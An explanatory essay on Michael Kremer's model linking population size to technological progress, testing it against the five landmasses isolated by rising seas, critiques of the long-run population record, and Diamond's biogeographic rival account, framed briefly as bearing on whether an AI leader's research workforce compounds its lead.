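# Isolated regions, population size and technology: what they suggest about an AI leader's advantage

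## Why a larger population might advance technology faster

Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice caps raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited parts of the world. For more than eleven thousand years, the people in each had almost no access to the others' inventions. By 1500, just after Columbus crossed the Atlantic, the largest of these landmasses (Africa, Asia and Europe together) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) took this ordering as evidence that larger populations make faster technological progress, which in turn supports still larger populations. If that explanation is right, a developer or country that can turn its output into more AI researchers would benefit from a similar feedback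 loop, and might move further ahead of its rivals as the larger landmasses moved ahead of the smaller ones.

### Inventors or crowding

The explanation starts from a property that economists call nonrivalry. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, which makes it a rival good, but its design is nonrival because any number of farmers can use it at once without wearing it out. Inventing the design takes the same effort whether a village or a continent will benefit. Kremer takes this point from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer and applies it to population. If a society always puts the same share of its effort into invention, a society ten times as large makes ten times the effort, and every member can use all the results.

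Simon Kuznets in 1960, and Julian Simon in two later books, had already argued that a larger population spurs technological change because it contains more potential inventors. If each person has the same small chance of discovering something useful, a larger society should make more discoveries even if its people are no cleverer or better taught. This tendency of a larger population or research workforce to make faster progress is called the scale effect.

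In an older rival account, the economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that hardship links population to invention, because people adopt new methods when they have become too numerous for the old ones to feed. The two accounts make different predictions when populations differ in size but not in crowding. A small island filled to capacity is under as much pressure as a full continent, so Boserup's account gives no obvious reason for the continent to move ahead, while the inventor account does. Kremer objects that incomes and the pace of technological change have risen together, whereas invention driven by hardship should have slowed as people grew richer. That is a good argument about the last two centuries, but it has less force for earlier millennia, when incomes barely moved. The record of world population cannot settle the matter either, because in 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee combined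 Boserup's idea with a limit on food and also obtained accelerating growth.

### Kremer's model, step by step

The simple version of Kremer's model has three assumptions. The first concerns production:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, p is population and T is land. A is the technology level, meaning how much a population can produce from given people and land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and governs how much extra hands add when the land stays the same. With α = 2/3, Kremer's illustrative value, ten percent more people on the same fields produce only about 6.6 percent more food. Fixing the amount of land and setting T to 1, income per person is

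y = Y/p = A / p^(1−α)

which rises with technology and falls with crowding.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. There is some level of income, ȳ, at which births just balance deaths. Above it the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. The simple model lets this adjustment happen instantly, so income always sits at ȳ and technology alone fixes the number of people:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

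When α is 2/3, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3, so doubling technology eventually multiplies the population by eight and leaves income per person unchanged. Because of this Malthusian feedback, better methods in early societies raised the number of people per square kilometre but barely raised their incomes, which is why economists infer those societies' technology from their population density.

The third assumption is the argument of Kuznets and Simon in its plainest form. If each person contributes research at a constant rate g, technology grows at the rate

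(dA/dt)/A = g · p

Putting the pieces together takes two lines. Because p moves with A raised to the power 1/(1−α), the growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Substituting g·p for the latter gives

(dp/dt)/p = g · p / (1−α)

The percentage growth rate of population is thus proportional to population itself. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and its formula gives an infinite population at a finite date. In exponential growth, by contrast, the rate is constant, as with money at fixed interest.

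Suppose two populations of 100 million both start growing at 0.1 percent a year. One keeps that rate forever, while the other follows Kremer's equation, so its growth rate doubles whenever its population does.

| Years elapsed | Constant 0.1% a year (millions) | Kremer's equation (millions) | Growth rate under Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 165 | 200 | 0.2% |
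| 750 | 212 | 400 | 0.4% |
| 875 | 240 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 937.5 | 255 | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 272 | infinite | infinite |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a thousand years. The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first five centuries. The time left before the formula gives infinity is one divided by the current growth rate, so it is a thousand years at 0.1 percent and a hundred years at 1 percent.

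For much of the past, the world's population did grow roughly like this. In the estimates Kremer assembled, it was 170 million in the year 1 and growing by 0.06 percent a year, 900 million in 1800 and growing by about 0.6 percent, and three billion in 1960 and growing by 2 percent. Between 1800 and 1960, population rose 3.4-fold and its growth rate 3.5-fold. Over 37 periods reaching back a million years, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The line relating the two passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires.

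The population figures before 200 BC are guesswork based on archaeology and anthropology, with no censuses to draw on. Kremer notes that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, since an undercount in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast and so pairs low population with high growth. A deeper weakness is that there is only one world history to test, so anything else that accelerated alongside population could also explain the pattern. Kremer concedes that, for some settings, adding a term that grows exponentially with the calendar year can leave population with no explanatory power in the regression.

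Comparing modern countries does little to test whether larger populations advance technology faster, because technology spreads across borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer because it had the schooling and institutions to use technology mostly invented elsewhere. If technology spreads between countries at all, even with a very long lag, the model gives no reason to expect the more populous country to be ahead. Only populations that exchange no technology provide separate instances of the same process, which is why Kremer's argument relies so heavily on comparing five landmasses cut off by the rising seas.

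Poverty in large countries raises another difficulty. If poor people have less opportunity to invent, then adding people to a fixed amount of land could lower research output by making everyone poorer. Kremer calculates that if land's share of output is one-third, a population increase not caused by better technology slows technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Doubling someone's income would have to make that person more than eight times as likely to invent. And in the Malthusian story, population grows because technology has already improved, so income does not fall as numbers rise, and the long-run relation between population and technological progress still holds. This defence works for averages over millennia, but Kremer accepts that over a few centuries differences in institutions can easily outweigh differences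 in population.

### How the returns to research vary

The third assumption is the most fragile. It makes research output exactly proportional to the number of people, and it makes each discovery raise technology by the same percentage however much people already know. Kremer therefore adopts a more general equation, building on one by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g · p^λ · A^φ

The exponent λ measures how research output changes with the number of researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and at λ = 0.5 doubling their number raises output by only 41 percent. λ can also exceed 1. Kuznets noted how much innovation comes out of cities and thought that larger populations allow closer intellectual contact and finer specialisation, which would make each researcher more productive.

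The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the next advance. At φ = 1, a constant workforce improves technology by a constant percentage each year. At φ = 0, it adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Whenever φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time if the workforce is constant, and only a growing workforce can keep the rate steady. Above 1, the growth rate rises even with a constant workforce. The total feedback from technology to its own progress, written θ, depends on φ, on λ and on how many extra researchers better technology supports.

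Since technology and population rose together for most of history, the long record cannot separate the effect of population on technological growth (λ) from the effect of existing technology (φ). The population growth rate is proportional to p raised to the power λ − (1−α)(1−φ), and the data show only that this combined power is about 1. The same population figures could therefore arise with λ = 0 and φ = 4, in which case technological growth would depend only on existing technology and not on the number of people. Kremer rejects this with modern evidence. At φ = 4, the growth rate of technology rises with the cube of its level, so the doubling of technology after the Second World War should have multiplied the growth rate by eight, which did not happen. A similar argument rules out any φ above 1 for the twentieth century, although φ could have been higher in the past and fallen later. Kremer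 considers that less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

To find both exponents, Kremer adds a second equation from the modern period. When population grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(1−φ). Kremer assumes that technology grows at 2 percent a year and that population in the economies that do the research grows at 1 percent, which makes λ equal to 2(1−φ). The historical condition, with α = 2/3, makes λ equal to 1 + (1−φ)/3. Both equations hold only if φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

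With these values, a larger workforce is slightly more productive per head, but progress gets much harder as technology advances. If technology rises tenfold and the workforce stays the same, technology's growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was. The workforce has to double each time technology quadruples to keep the growth rate constant.

The values are illustrative and should not carry much weight. Kremer's direct estimates of the combined power run from 0.91 to 1.43 depending on the years included and the weighting, and he advises taking them with a grain of salt. Using those two extremes instead of 1 in the same pair of equations gives a λ from about 1.1 to 1.7 and a φ from about 0.46 down to 0.14. The calculation also uses population as a stand-in for the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grew faster than the population, the same 2 percent progress would imply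 a smaller return to research effort than Kremer's figures suggest.

### Why the growth could not continue

Hyperbolic growth, taken literally, leads to an infinite population on a definite date. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published such a date, Friday, 13 November 2026, in the journal *Science*. They assumed that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so that larger populations grow faster, and fitted a curve to population estimates covering nearly two thousand years. They did not have an economic model. In their formula, world population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left before the final date.

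The formula did well for three decades. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual number was 5.3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, dates the loss of accuracy to around 1993. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, the United Nations announced the eight-billionth person on 15 November 2022, but the formula gives about 45 billion for that day. The formula's final date has now passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the population at around 8.3 billion.

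The choice of day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had an error of five and a half years either way. Cohen's more serious criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The curve did not include this possibility, but von Foerster had it in mind. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek case for limiting population growth before the planet's finite resources did so.

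Kremer's model can account for the failure once it drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Population can grow only so fast, because children take time to be born and grow up. Technology has no such limit in the model, because its growth rate keeps rising with population. Eventually technology improves too fast for population growth to absorb the gains, and income per person starts to rise. Richer people then have fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons from the economic literature, including longer education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Population growth peaks and then declines while incomes keep rising, which demographers call the demographic transition.

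World population growth peaked at over 2 percent a year in 1963, soon after von Foerster's paper, and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020, as Ortiz-Ospina (2026) shows in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. The researchers Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it to peak at only 9 billion, as early as 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

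Since the transition, better technology has no longer automatically led to more people, and therefore more researchers. Whether more people still bring faster progress is a separate question, and it now matters more. If φ were 1, a population of constant size could keep improving its technology at a constant rate indefinitely. With Kremer's φ of 2/5, its proportional progress would slow every year. In the long run, technology would grow by 2 percent a year if the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, and by 1 percent if the workforce grew by half a percent.

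## Kremer's comparison of five landmasses cut off by rising seas

Kremer treats the flooding of the land bridges as a natural experiment, an event outside anyone's control that separates groups much as a researcher would. It left people on five landmasses: the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island nearby. His calculations start at 10,000 BC, although the land bridges did not all flood at once and Flinders Island was probably cut off only about 8,700 years ago.

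He assumes that people everywhere began with similar technology and at the same density, 0.0307 per square kilometre, which is an estimated world population of 4 million divided by the combined area of the five landmasses. A region with twice the land therefore starts with twice the people and twice the potential inventors, so land area can substitute for initial population, which nobody can measure. Technology should then improve faster in the larger regions, and they should end up more densely populated. If technology improved for reasons unrelated to population size, land area should not predict either outcome.

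For about 1500, Kremer gives these figures, taken mostly from the *Atlas of World Population History* that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978:

| Landmass | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
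| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 |

In Kremer's model with α = 2/3, population density rises with the cube of the technology level, so the gaps in technology are smaller than the gaps in density. The Old World was about 13 times as densely populated as the Americas, which implies technology about 2.4 times as productive. It was about 186 times as densely populated as Australia, which implies technology 5.7 times as productive. Both technology estimates assume land of equal quality.

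### The odds of this ranking

Four regions can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If population had no effect on technology and every ranking were equally likely, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank the same by technology as by size would be 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region raises the number of rankings to 120 and lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

Density alone does not support the whole ranking. Estimates of Tasmania's population run from 1,200 to 5,000, so its density could have been anywhere from below Australia's to almost three times as high. Kremer ranks Tasmania below Australia for two other reasons. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. They also had better land. More than half of mainland Australia is desert with less than 30 centimetres of rain a year, so a similar density suggests that Tasmanians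 were getting less out of their land. Both reasons are sensible, but they involve judgement that the odds don't account for. Leaving Australia and Tasmania unranked against each other would double the chance of a match, to 1 in 12 without Flinders Island and 1 in 60 with it.

The ranking of the larger regions by population density is much more certain. McEvedy and Jones's population estimate for the Americas is at the low end of a wide range, but the Americas would have needed about 186 million people to match the Old World's density.

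Flinders Island is the weakest addition to Kremer's comparison. Its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, and Kremer counts this as the lowest level of technology. He gives the island's area as about 680 square kilometres in his text, but the entry in his table works out to 6,800. The island is the smallest of the five either way, so the ranking doesn't change, but the discrepancy affects how to interpret the extinction. At the assumed starting density, 6,800 square kilometres would hold about 209 people and 680 would hold about 21. A group of 21 could die out through a few bad years or a shortage of partners, whatever its technology.

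The odds also assume that the regions are independent. Mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were joined before the seas rose, so their people probably shared many tools and faced similar plants and animals. If these common origins meant that the three always ranked next to one another, only 36 orders would be possible instead of 120, and the chance of a match would be 1 in 36.

Most importantly, the calculation tests population only against chance. Larger landmasses may also have had more plants and animals suitable for farming, or more land at similar latitudes across which crops could spread. Either advantage could produce the same order even if the number of inventors had no effect, so a low probability of coincidence does not distinguish population from these other explanations.

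### Calculating the densities by hand

Kremer also calculates how densely populated each region should have become. He starts from the growth equation of his simple model:

(dp/dt)/p = g · p / (1−α)

Dividing both sides by p and integrating from the starting population p₀ gives

1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − [g/(1−α)] · t

Density, d, is population divided by land area, T. Multiplying through by T therefore gives

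1/d(t) = 1/d₀ − [g/(1−α)] · t · T

and turning this over gives the density itself:

d(t) = 1 / (1/d₀ − [g/(1−α)] · t · T)

The equation is easier to follow when inverted, because 1/d is the land per person. This starts at about 32.5 square kilometres in every region. As technology improves, a region supports more people, and the land per person shrinks by a fixed amount each year. That amount is proportional to the region's size, because a larger region started with more inventors. When the land per person reaches zero, the formula gives an infinite population.

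Kremer has no direct measure of g, so he chooses the value that gives the Old World its actual density in 1500, after 11,500 years. This makes g/(1−α) equal to 0.0335 per billion people. Land area must therefore be in billions of square kilometres, so T is 0.08398 for the Old World. Land per person there falls by 0.0335 × 0.08398, or about 0.0028 square kilometres a year. Over 11,500 years it falls by about 32.3 square kilometres to 0.2, or 4.85 people per square kilometre.

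The same value of g/(1−α) then gives predictions for the other regions:

| Landmass | Fall in land per person by 1500 (km²) | Land per person left (km²) | Predicted density | Kremer's figure for about 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 32.34 | 0.21 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 14.80 | 17.74 | 0.0564 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 2.96 | 29.58 | 0.0338 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.03 | 32.52 | 0.0308 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

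The model predicts 2.2 million people for the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure of 14 million. Density there rose almost twelvefold from the assumed starting point, but the model predicts that it would less than double.

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are much closer, but they barely differ from the starting density, so assuming no change in either place for 11,500 years would have worked just as well. Kremer makes a better case from the overall pattern. Australia had more than 100 times Tasmania's land and a similar density, while the Old World had 11 times Australia's land and more than 150 times its density. This fits the model, which implies that size should matter little among small regions and a great deal among large ones, because growth has had time to accelerate only in the large ones.

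### How fragile the fit is

In the model, more than 99 percent of the Old World's original land per person is gone by 1500. The predicted density depends on the small remainder, so it is very sensitive to g/(1−α). Lowering that value by 1 percent cuts the Old World's predicted density from 4.85 people per square kilometre to 1.9, while raising it by 1 percent makes the population infinite around 1460. Even rounding the value from about 0.03348 to 0.0335 raises the predicted density from 4.85 to 5.3.

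The fitted value also implies that the Old World's population was growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would become infinite about 73 years later. In the estimates Kremer assembled, the whole world's population grew by only 0.25 percent a year from 1500 to 1600. The model reaches the right density in 1500 only by putting far too much of the growth just before that date.

No single value of g/(1−α) comes close to matching both the Old World and the Americas if both start at 0.0307 people per square kilometre. Matching the density of the Americas would take a value of about 0.067, roughly twice the fitted one. At that rate, the model would give the Old World an infinite population by about 4250 BC.

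Kremer acknowledges that his prediction for the Americas is too low. He suggests that the world may have had more than 4 million people in 10,000 BC, since some estimates are as high as 10 million. He also suggests that it may be wrong to treat the Old World as one population that includes sub-Saharan Africa, because contact across the Sahara was extremely limited. If the starting population was 10 million and sub-Saharan Africa was a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, a little over half the actual figure.

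That correction makes the fit worse for Australia. With 10 million people at the start and the Old World still in one piece, the model predicts 0.084 people per square kilometre there, more than three times the actual figure. Kremer suggests that Australia may have started at a lower density because its land was poorer or because it became isolated earlier. This is plausible, but the comparison depends on the assumption that all regions started at the same density. If each region can have its own, the model can fit almost any set of results.

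His other explanations concern the research equation. The simple version sets λ, the exponent on population, and φ, the exponent on existing technology, to 1. Kremer suggests that the invention of farming in the Americas may have been one of several related discoveries that each made the next easier, so that φ was temporarily high. The economist David Romer pointed out to him that a λ below 1 and a φ above 1 could fit what happened in the Americas. Population would then matter less, which would shrink the Old World's advantage, and existing technology would speed up progress more. But Kremer had already ruled out a φ above 1 for the twentieth century. He also mentions the assumption that inventions spread instantly within each region, which is especially doubtful for a landmass as large as the Old World.

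The fitted research parameter is also about six times as large as the effect Kremer found in the history of world population. It means that each additional billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to annual population growth. He attributes part of the gap to the spread of technology between regions. If the whole world shared its inventions and began with 10 million people, the required value would be only 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points per billion. The calibration also leaves out random events. In a model where growth feeds on itself, lucky early discoveries raise the average outcome by more than unlucky setbacks lower it, so a calculation without luck requires a higher parameter to reach the same population.

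Kremer finds it surprising that such a crude model fits as well as it does. The model does fit the ranking and the general pattern. But the calibration is a weak numerical test, because one result was fixed in advance, two hardly differ from no change, and one is wrong by a factor of six.

### The disputed history of world population

The regional comparison matters despite these faults because Kremer's other main evidence, the acceleration of world population growth over thousands of years, is in dispute. Comparing regions in 1500 does not require knowing how fast the world's population grew in 3000 BC. The differences in density among the three largest landmasses are also far bigger than the errors at issue in the long historical record. And the comparison concerns the centuries before industry, the part of the record that critics find least informative.

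In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. McEvedy and Jones were candid about their early estimates, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," in a passage that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reproduced in 2020.

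Whether Kremer's data show population growth speeding up depends on one uncertain figure, the world's population in the year 1. His main series puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth sped up from about 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent afterwards. But an appendix to the same paper includes estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose midpoints are 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. With the same starting population of 4 million, growth then slows from 0.043 to 0.035 percent a year.

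Garfinkel also tested the pattern statistically, assuming that the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to a power b. If b is 0, growth is exponential, and if b is 1, it follows Kremer's simple model. Starting in 10,000 BC and adding one period at a time, he could not distinguish b from 0 until about 1750, although it was clearly below 1. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was positive for most of the record, but mainly because of one period, 10,000 to 5000 BC, which includes the early adoption of farming.

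Including the Industrial Revolution does produce a clearly positive b, but Garfinkel argues that this is weak evidence about earlier growth. A population that did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year would also produce a positive b. The full record therefore fits a single break about as well as thousands of years of gradual acceleration. Garfinkel leans towards a single break, but he considers the early data too unreliable to conclude much either way.

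Garfinkel gives somewhat more weight to radiocarbon evidence. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones and other remains from a region, then use the number from each period, adjusted for the loss of older material, as a rough guide to the population at the time. Most of the studies he looked at show a sharp rise in population, which their authors often link to intensive farming. In many regions, the population then levelled off or fell.

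Other radiocarbon studies show similarly uneven growth. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Population there appears to have grown from about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* finds that population rose overall, but with four periods of growth, two of decline and long periods of little change.

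Kremer's mechanism is compatible with uneven growth. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* proposes that population size and innovation probably reinforced each other, producing repeated waves of accelerating growth that were followed by crises. On that account, more people led to more invention, but the gains did not build up smoothly over ten thousand years.

The radiocarbon evidence also has problems. In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it could track population growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made, since both affect what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these studies are almost useless for settling the dispute.

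The economist David Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on the wrong value of b. Growth is proportional to population when b equals 1, but any b above 0 makes growth accelerate and, if nothing intervenes, leads to infinity at a finite date. Roodman had estimated the equivalent exponent for world economic output since 10,000 BC at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). At that value, each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. Garfinkel agreed that whether b exceeds 0 is the more important question.

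However, the problem with the data also affects Roodman's estimate. For most of history, his output series is largely population multiplied by an income close to subsistence. His figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people at $400 each. The estimate also covers the Industrial Revolution, so it is open to Garfinkel's objection that one large break can look like a long acceleration.

Roodman's own tests give that objection some support. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and used it to simulate the next 120 years many times. He reported for Open Philanthropy that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Similar tests for 1870 and 1913 put actual output above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. Roodman took this as a strong sign that the nineteenth century had broken with the past, and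 he told Garfinkel that growth may be better understood as a series of bursts.

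## Eurasia, the Americas and mainland Australia: population against geography

In 1500 the three largest isolated regions, the Old World, the Americas and mainland Australia, ranked in the same order by technology as by size. They also ranked in that order by how many of their wild plants and animals people could farm, and the main rival explanation is based on this ranking.

### What each region had by 1500

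How long people had lived in each place does not explain the order. Modern humans had reached Australia by at least 45,000 years ago. They first reached North America between 20,000 and 15,000 years ago, according to *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019). Australia was therefore settled at least 25,000 years earlier, yet by 1500 the Americas were ahead on most of the usual measures.

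| | Old World | Americas | Mainland Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Several independent beginnings, the earliest in the Near East | Independent beginnings in Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America | No crop farming |
| Metals | Iron and steel | Gold, silver, copper and bronze, but no smelted iron | None |
| Writing | Many scripts, paper and printing | Maya script, Mexican books, knotted-cord records in the Andes | None, though people carried carved message sticks |
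| Transport | Carts, horses, ocean-going ships, compasses | Llamas, Inca roads, canoes and rafts; wheels only on toys | Foot travel and canoes |
| Cities | Several with hundreds of thousands of people | At least six with more than 40,000 people | None |
| Astronomy | Mathematical astronomy and instruments such as the astrolabe | Elaborate calendars, Maya tables for Venus and eclipses | Oral knowledge of the stars for seasons and navigation |

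Societies reached these achievements in different orders. The Maya could predict eclipses but had no iron tools, and Teotihuacan, near present-day Mexico City, was one of the world's ten largest cities around AD 400 even though nobody there used carts.

A ranking by farming and metals also leaves out much of what Australians made. Their ground-edge axes, some more than 40,000 years old, are among the earliest known anywhere. At Budj Bim in south-western Victoria, the Gunditjmara people dug channels through an old lava flow and added stone weirs and ponds to trap eels and keep them alive. Parts of the system are about 6,600 years old. At Brewarrina in New South Wales, stone fish traps run for several hundred metres along the Barwon River. The traps at both sites raised the amount of food people could get from a given place, which is what the technology level A measures, so "hunter-gatherers"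 is too crude a label for the people who built them.

### Scoring technology in 1500

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) quantified this kind of comparison. They recorded which of 24 technologies people used around 1500 in what are now more than a hundred countries, leaving out anything that Europeans introduced later. They gave agriculture, transport, communications, industry and the military each a score from 0 to 1, then averaged the five. Where several cultures lived within one country's modern borders, they scored the most advanced.

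The average was 0.86 for Europe, 0.66 for Asia, 0.32 for Africa, 0.14 for the Americas and 0.12 for Oceania. This agrees with Kremer's ranking, but the gap between the Americas and Oceania is tiny because of which technologies are on the list. Hand cultivation counts for two of the three points for agriculture, so a society that gardened by hand and had nothing else on the list would score 0.13. That is the highest score in Oceania and almost the average for the Americas. The industry category contains only iron and steel, so Andean bronze adds nothing to the score, and the list omits calendars, astronomy and irrigation. Hunter-gatherers with none of the listed technologies would score zero, which is the lowest score in Oceania and presumably Australia's.

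The scores are good evidence that the Old World was far ahead in iron, ships, guns and printing, but they are little help in judging how far the Americas were ahead of Australia.

Comin and colleagues also tested the effect of population by comparing technology in 1500 with population in the year 1 across 98 countries, allowing for initial differences in technology. A country with twice the population scored about 0.05 higher on technology in 1500. This result fits the inventor account, but the method may have contributed to it, since a more populous country probably contained more cultures from which to pick the most advanced. Most of these countries also exchanged technology with their neighbours. A similar test from 1500 to the present found no advantage for countries that had more people in 1500.

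### Domesticable species and the east-west axis

The geographer Jared Diamond set out the main rival explanation in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In Diamond's account, Eurasia had far more species worth domesticating, so farming began there earlier. Farming produced surplus food, which supported the rulers, craftsmen and scribes who developed states, metalworking and writing.

*Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development* (Olsson and Hibbs, 2002) compiles the numbers behind this argument. It covers the world's 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, which are the most obvious candidates for cereal farming, and the 14 large, mostly plant-eating land mammals that people have domesticated, out of 148 candidates. Some species lived in more than one region.

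| Region | Heavy-seeded grasses | Large domesticated mammals | First domestication of any species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near East, Europe and North Africa | 33 | 9 | 8500 BC |
| East Asia | 6 | 7 | 7500 BC |
| Southeast Asia | 6 | 2 | Farming spread from China |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 0 | 4000 BC |
| Central America (including Mexico) | 5 | 0 | 3500 BC or 8000 BC |
| South America | 2 | 1 | 3500 BC or 5800 BC |
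| North America | 4 | 0 | 2500 BC or 3200 BC |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | None |

Where the table gives two dates, the earlier one comes from the archaeologist Bruce Smith and the later one from Diamond.

Diamond argues that people elsewhere had not overlooked species worth domesticating. Hunter-gatherers in New Guinea knew the uses of hundreds of local plants and animals. People south of the Sahara quickly took up herding when cattle reached them, and Native Americans became skilled riders soon after Europeans brought horses.

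The shape of the continents also affected how far crops could spread. Places at the same latitude have the same day length and often similar seasons, so Near Eastern crops could grow across much of Eurasia, whose longest axis runs east to west. The Americas run north to south, so crops had to cross deserts and rainforests and adapt to different seasons. Maize became a staple in eastern North America only around AD 900, thousands of years after people in Mexico domesticated it. Llamas never reached Mexico, where people knew the wheel but had no animal to pull a cart.

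Olsson and Hibbs built a model in which species matter and population size does not. Hunter-gatherers gradually learn to use the suitable species around them, and they begin farming once they know enough of them. The time they take is

t = κ / S

where S is the number of suitable species and κ is the same everywhere. Twice as many species halve the wait, and with too few species farming never begins. After the change to farming, people who do not have to produce food improve technology at the same percentage rate in every region. An early starter therefore stays ahead by a fixed ratio.

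That ratio can be large. Kremer's main series gives an average world population growth rate of 0.037 percent a year before the year 1. If farming populations grew at that rate and others barely grew, a region that started farming 5,000 years earlier than another would end up about six times as densely populated. The Near East had a 5,000-year lead over Mexico by Diamond's dates, so a head start could produce a big difference in density without any scale effect.

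With Smith's date for Mexico, however, the gap is only 500 years, and the same calculation gives the Near East an advantage of 20 percent. Koch and colleagues also date the beginnings of settled farming in the Americas to between 10,000 and 8,000 years ago. If these early dates are right, most of the Old World's lead must have arisen after farming began, perhaps from the faster spread of crops, the use of draught animals or the larger number of inventors. But the first domesticated plant can appear long before people live mainly by farming, so the effective delay may have been longer than 500 years.

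The regressions by Olsson and Hibbs give Diamond some support. Across eight regions, an index combining the plant and animal counts explains about two-thirds of the variation in how long ago farming began. Across 112 countries, the same index explains 38 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person in 1997, and it still has an effect after they control for political institutions. But the counts are regional, so the 112 countries have only seven different values of the index, which makes the evidence much weaker than 112 independent observations would be. The regression for farming dates also has little data behind it, since it fits three coefficients to eight observations.

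The counts are also open to question. The mammal count includes only species that people did domesticate, so a region where nobody domesticated a large mammal appears to have had no candidates. Diamond answers that the other 134 species had traits that ruled them out, such as aggression, panic or a refusal to breed in captivity. The plant count covers only grasses, although farmers in the Andes relied on potatoes and those in eastern North America grew sunflowers.

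### Why three continents cannot separate the explanations

Three regions can be ranked in only six orders, so a characteristic unrelated to technology has a one in six chance of matching the regions' technological ranking in 1500. Land area, the number of heavy-seeded grasses and the number of large domesticated mammals all match it. With only three observations, no statistical method can separate their effects.

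Land area also helps determine the other characteristics, because a larger landmass tends to contain more species. In Olsson and Hibbs's data, landmass size correlates at 0.50 with the species index and at 0.67 with the measure of east-west orientation. Land area, Kremer's proxy for initial population, is therefore also a rough proxy for the quality of the local plants and animals.

Biogeography can affect technology through population as well as independently of it. Through the Malthusian feedback, better crops lead to a larger population and so to more potential inventors. Diamond and Kremer could therefore both be right, since the available species may have determined which region grew first, and population may then have increased that region's lead. Their accounts conflict only over how much the extra people sped up later invention.

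### How many people lived in the Americas before 1492

Kremer's figure of 14 million for the Americas is far below most recent estimates. Koch and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates into a total of 60.5 million, with an interquartile range of 44.8 to 78.2 million. Using Kremer's land areas, his figures for the other regions and α = 2/3, the comparison changes as follows:

| | With 14 million people | With 60.5 million people |
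|---|---|---|
| People per km² in the Americas | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Old World density compared with the Americas | 13 times | 3.1 times |
| Implied Old World technology compared with the Americas | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| American density compared with Australia | 14 times | about 60 times |
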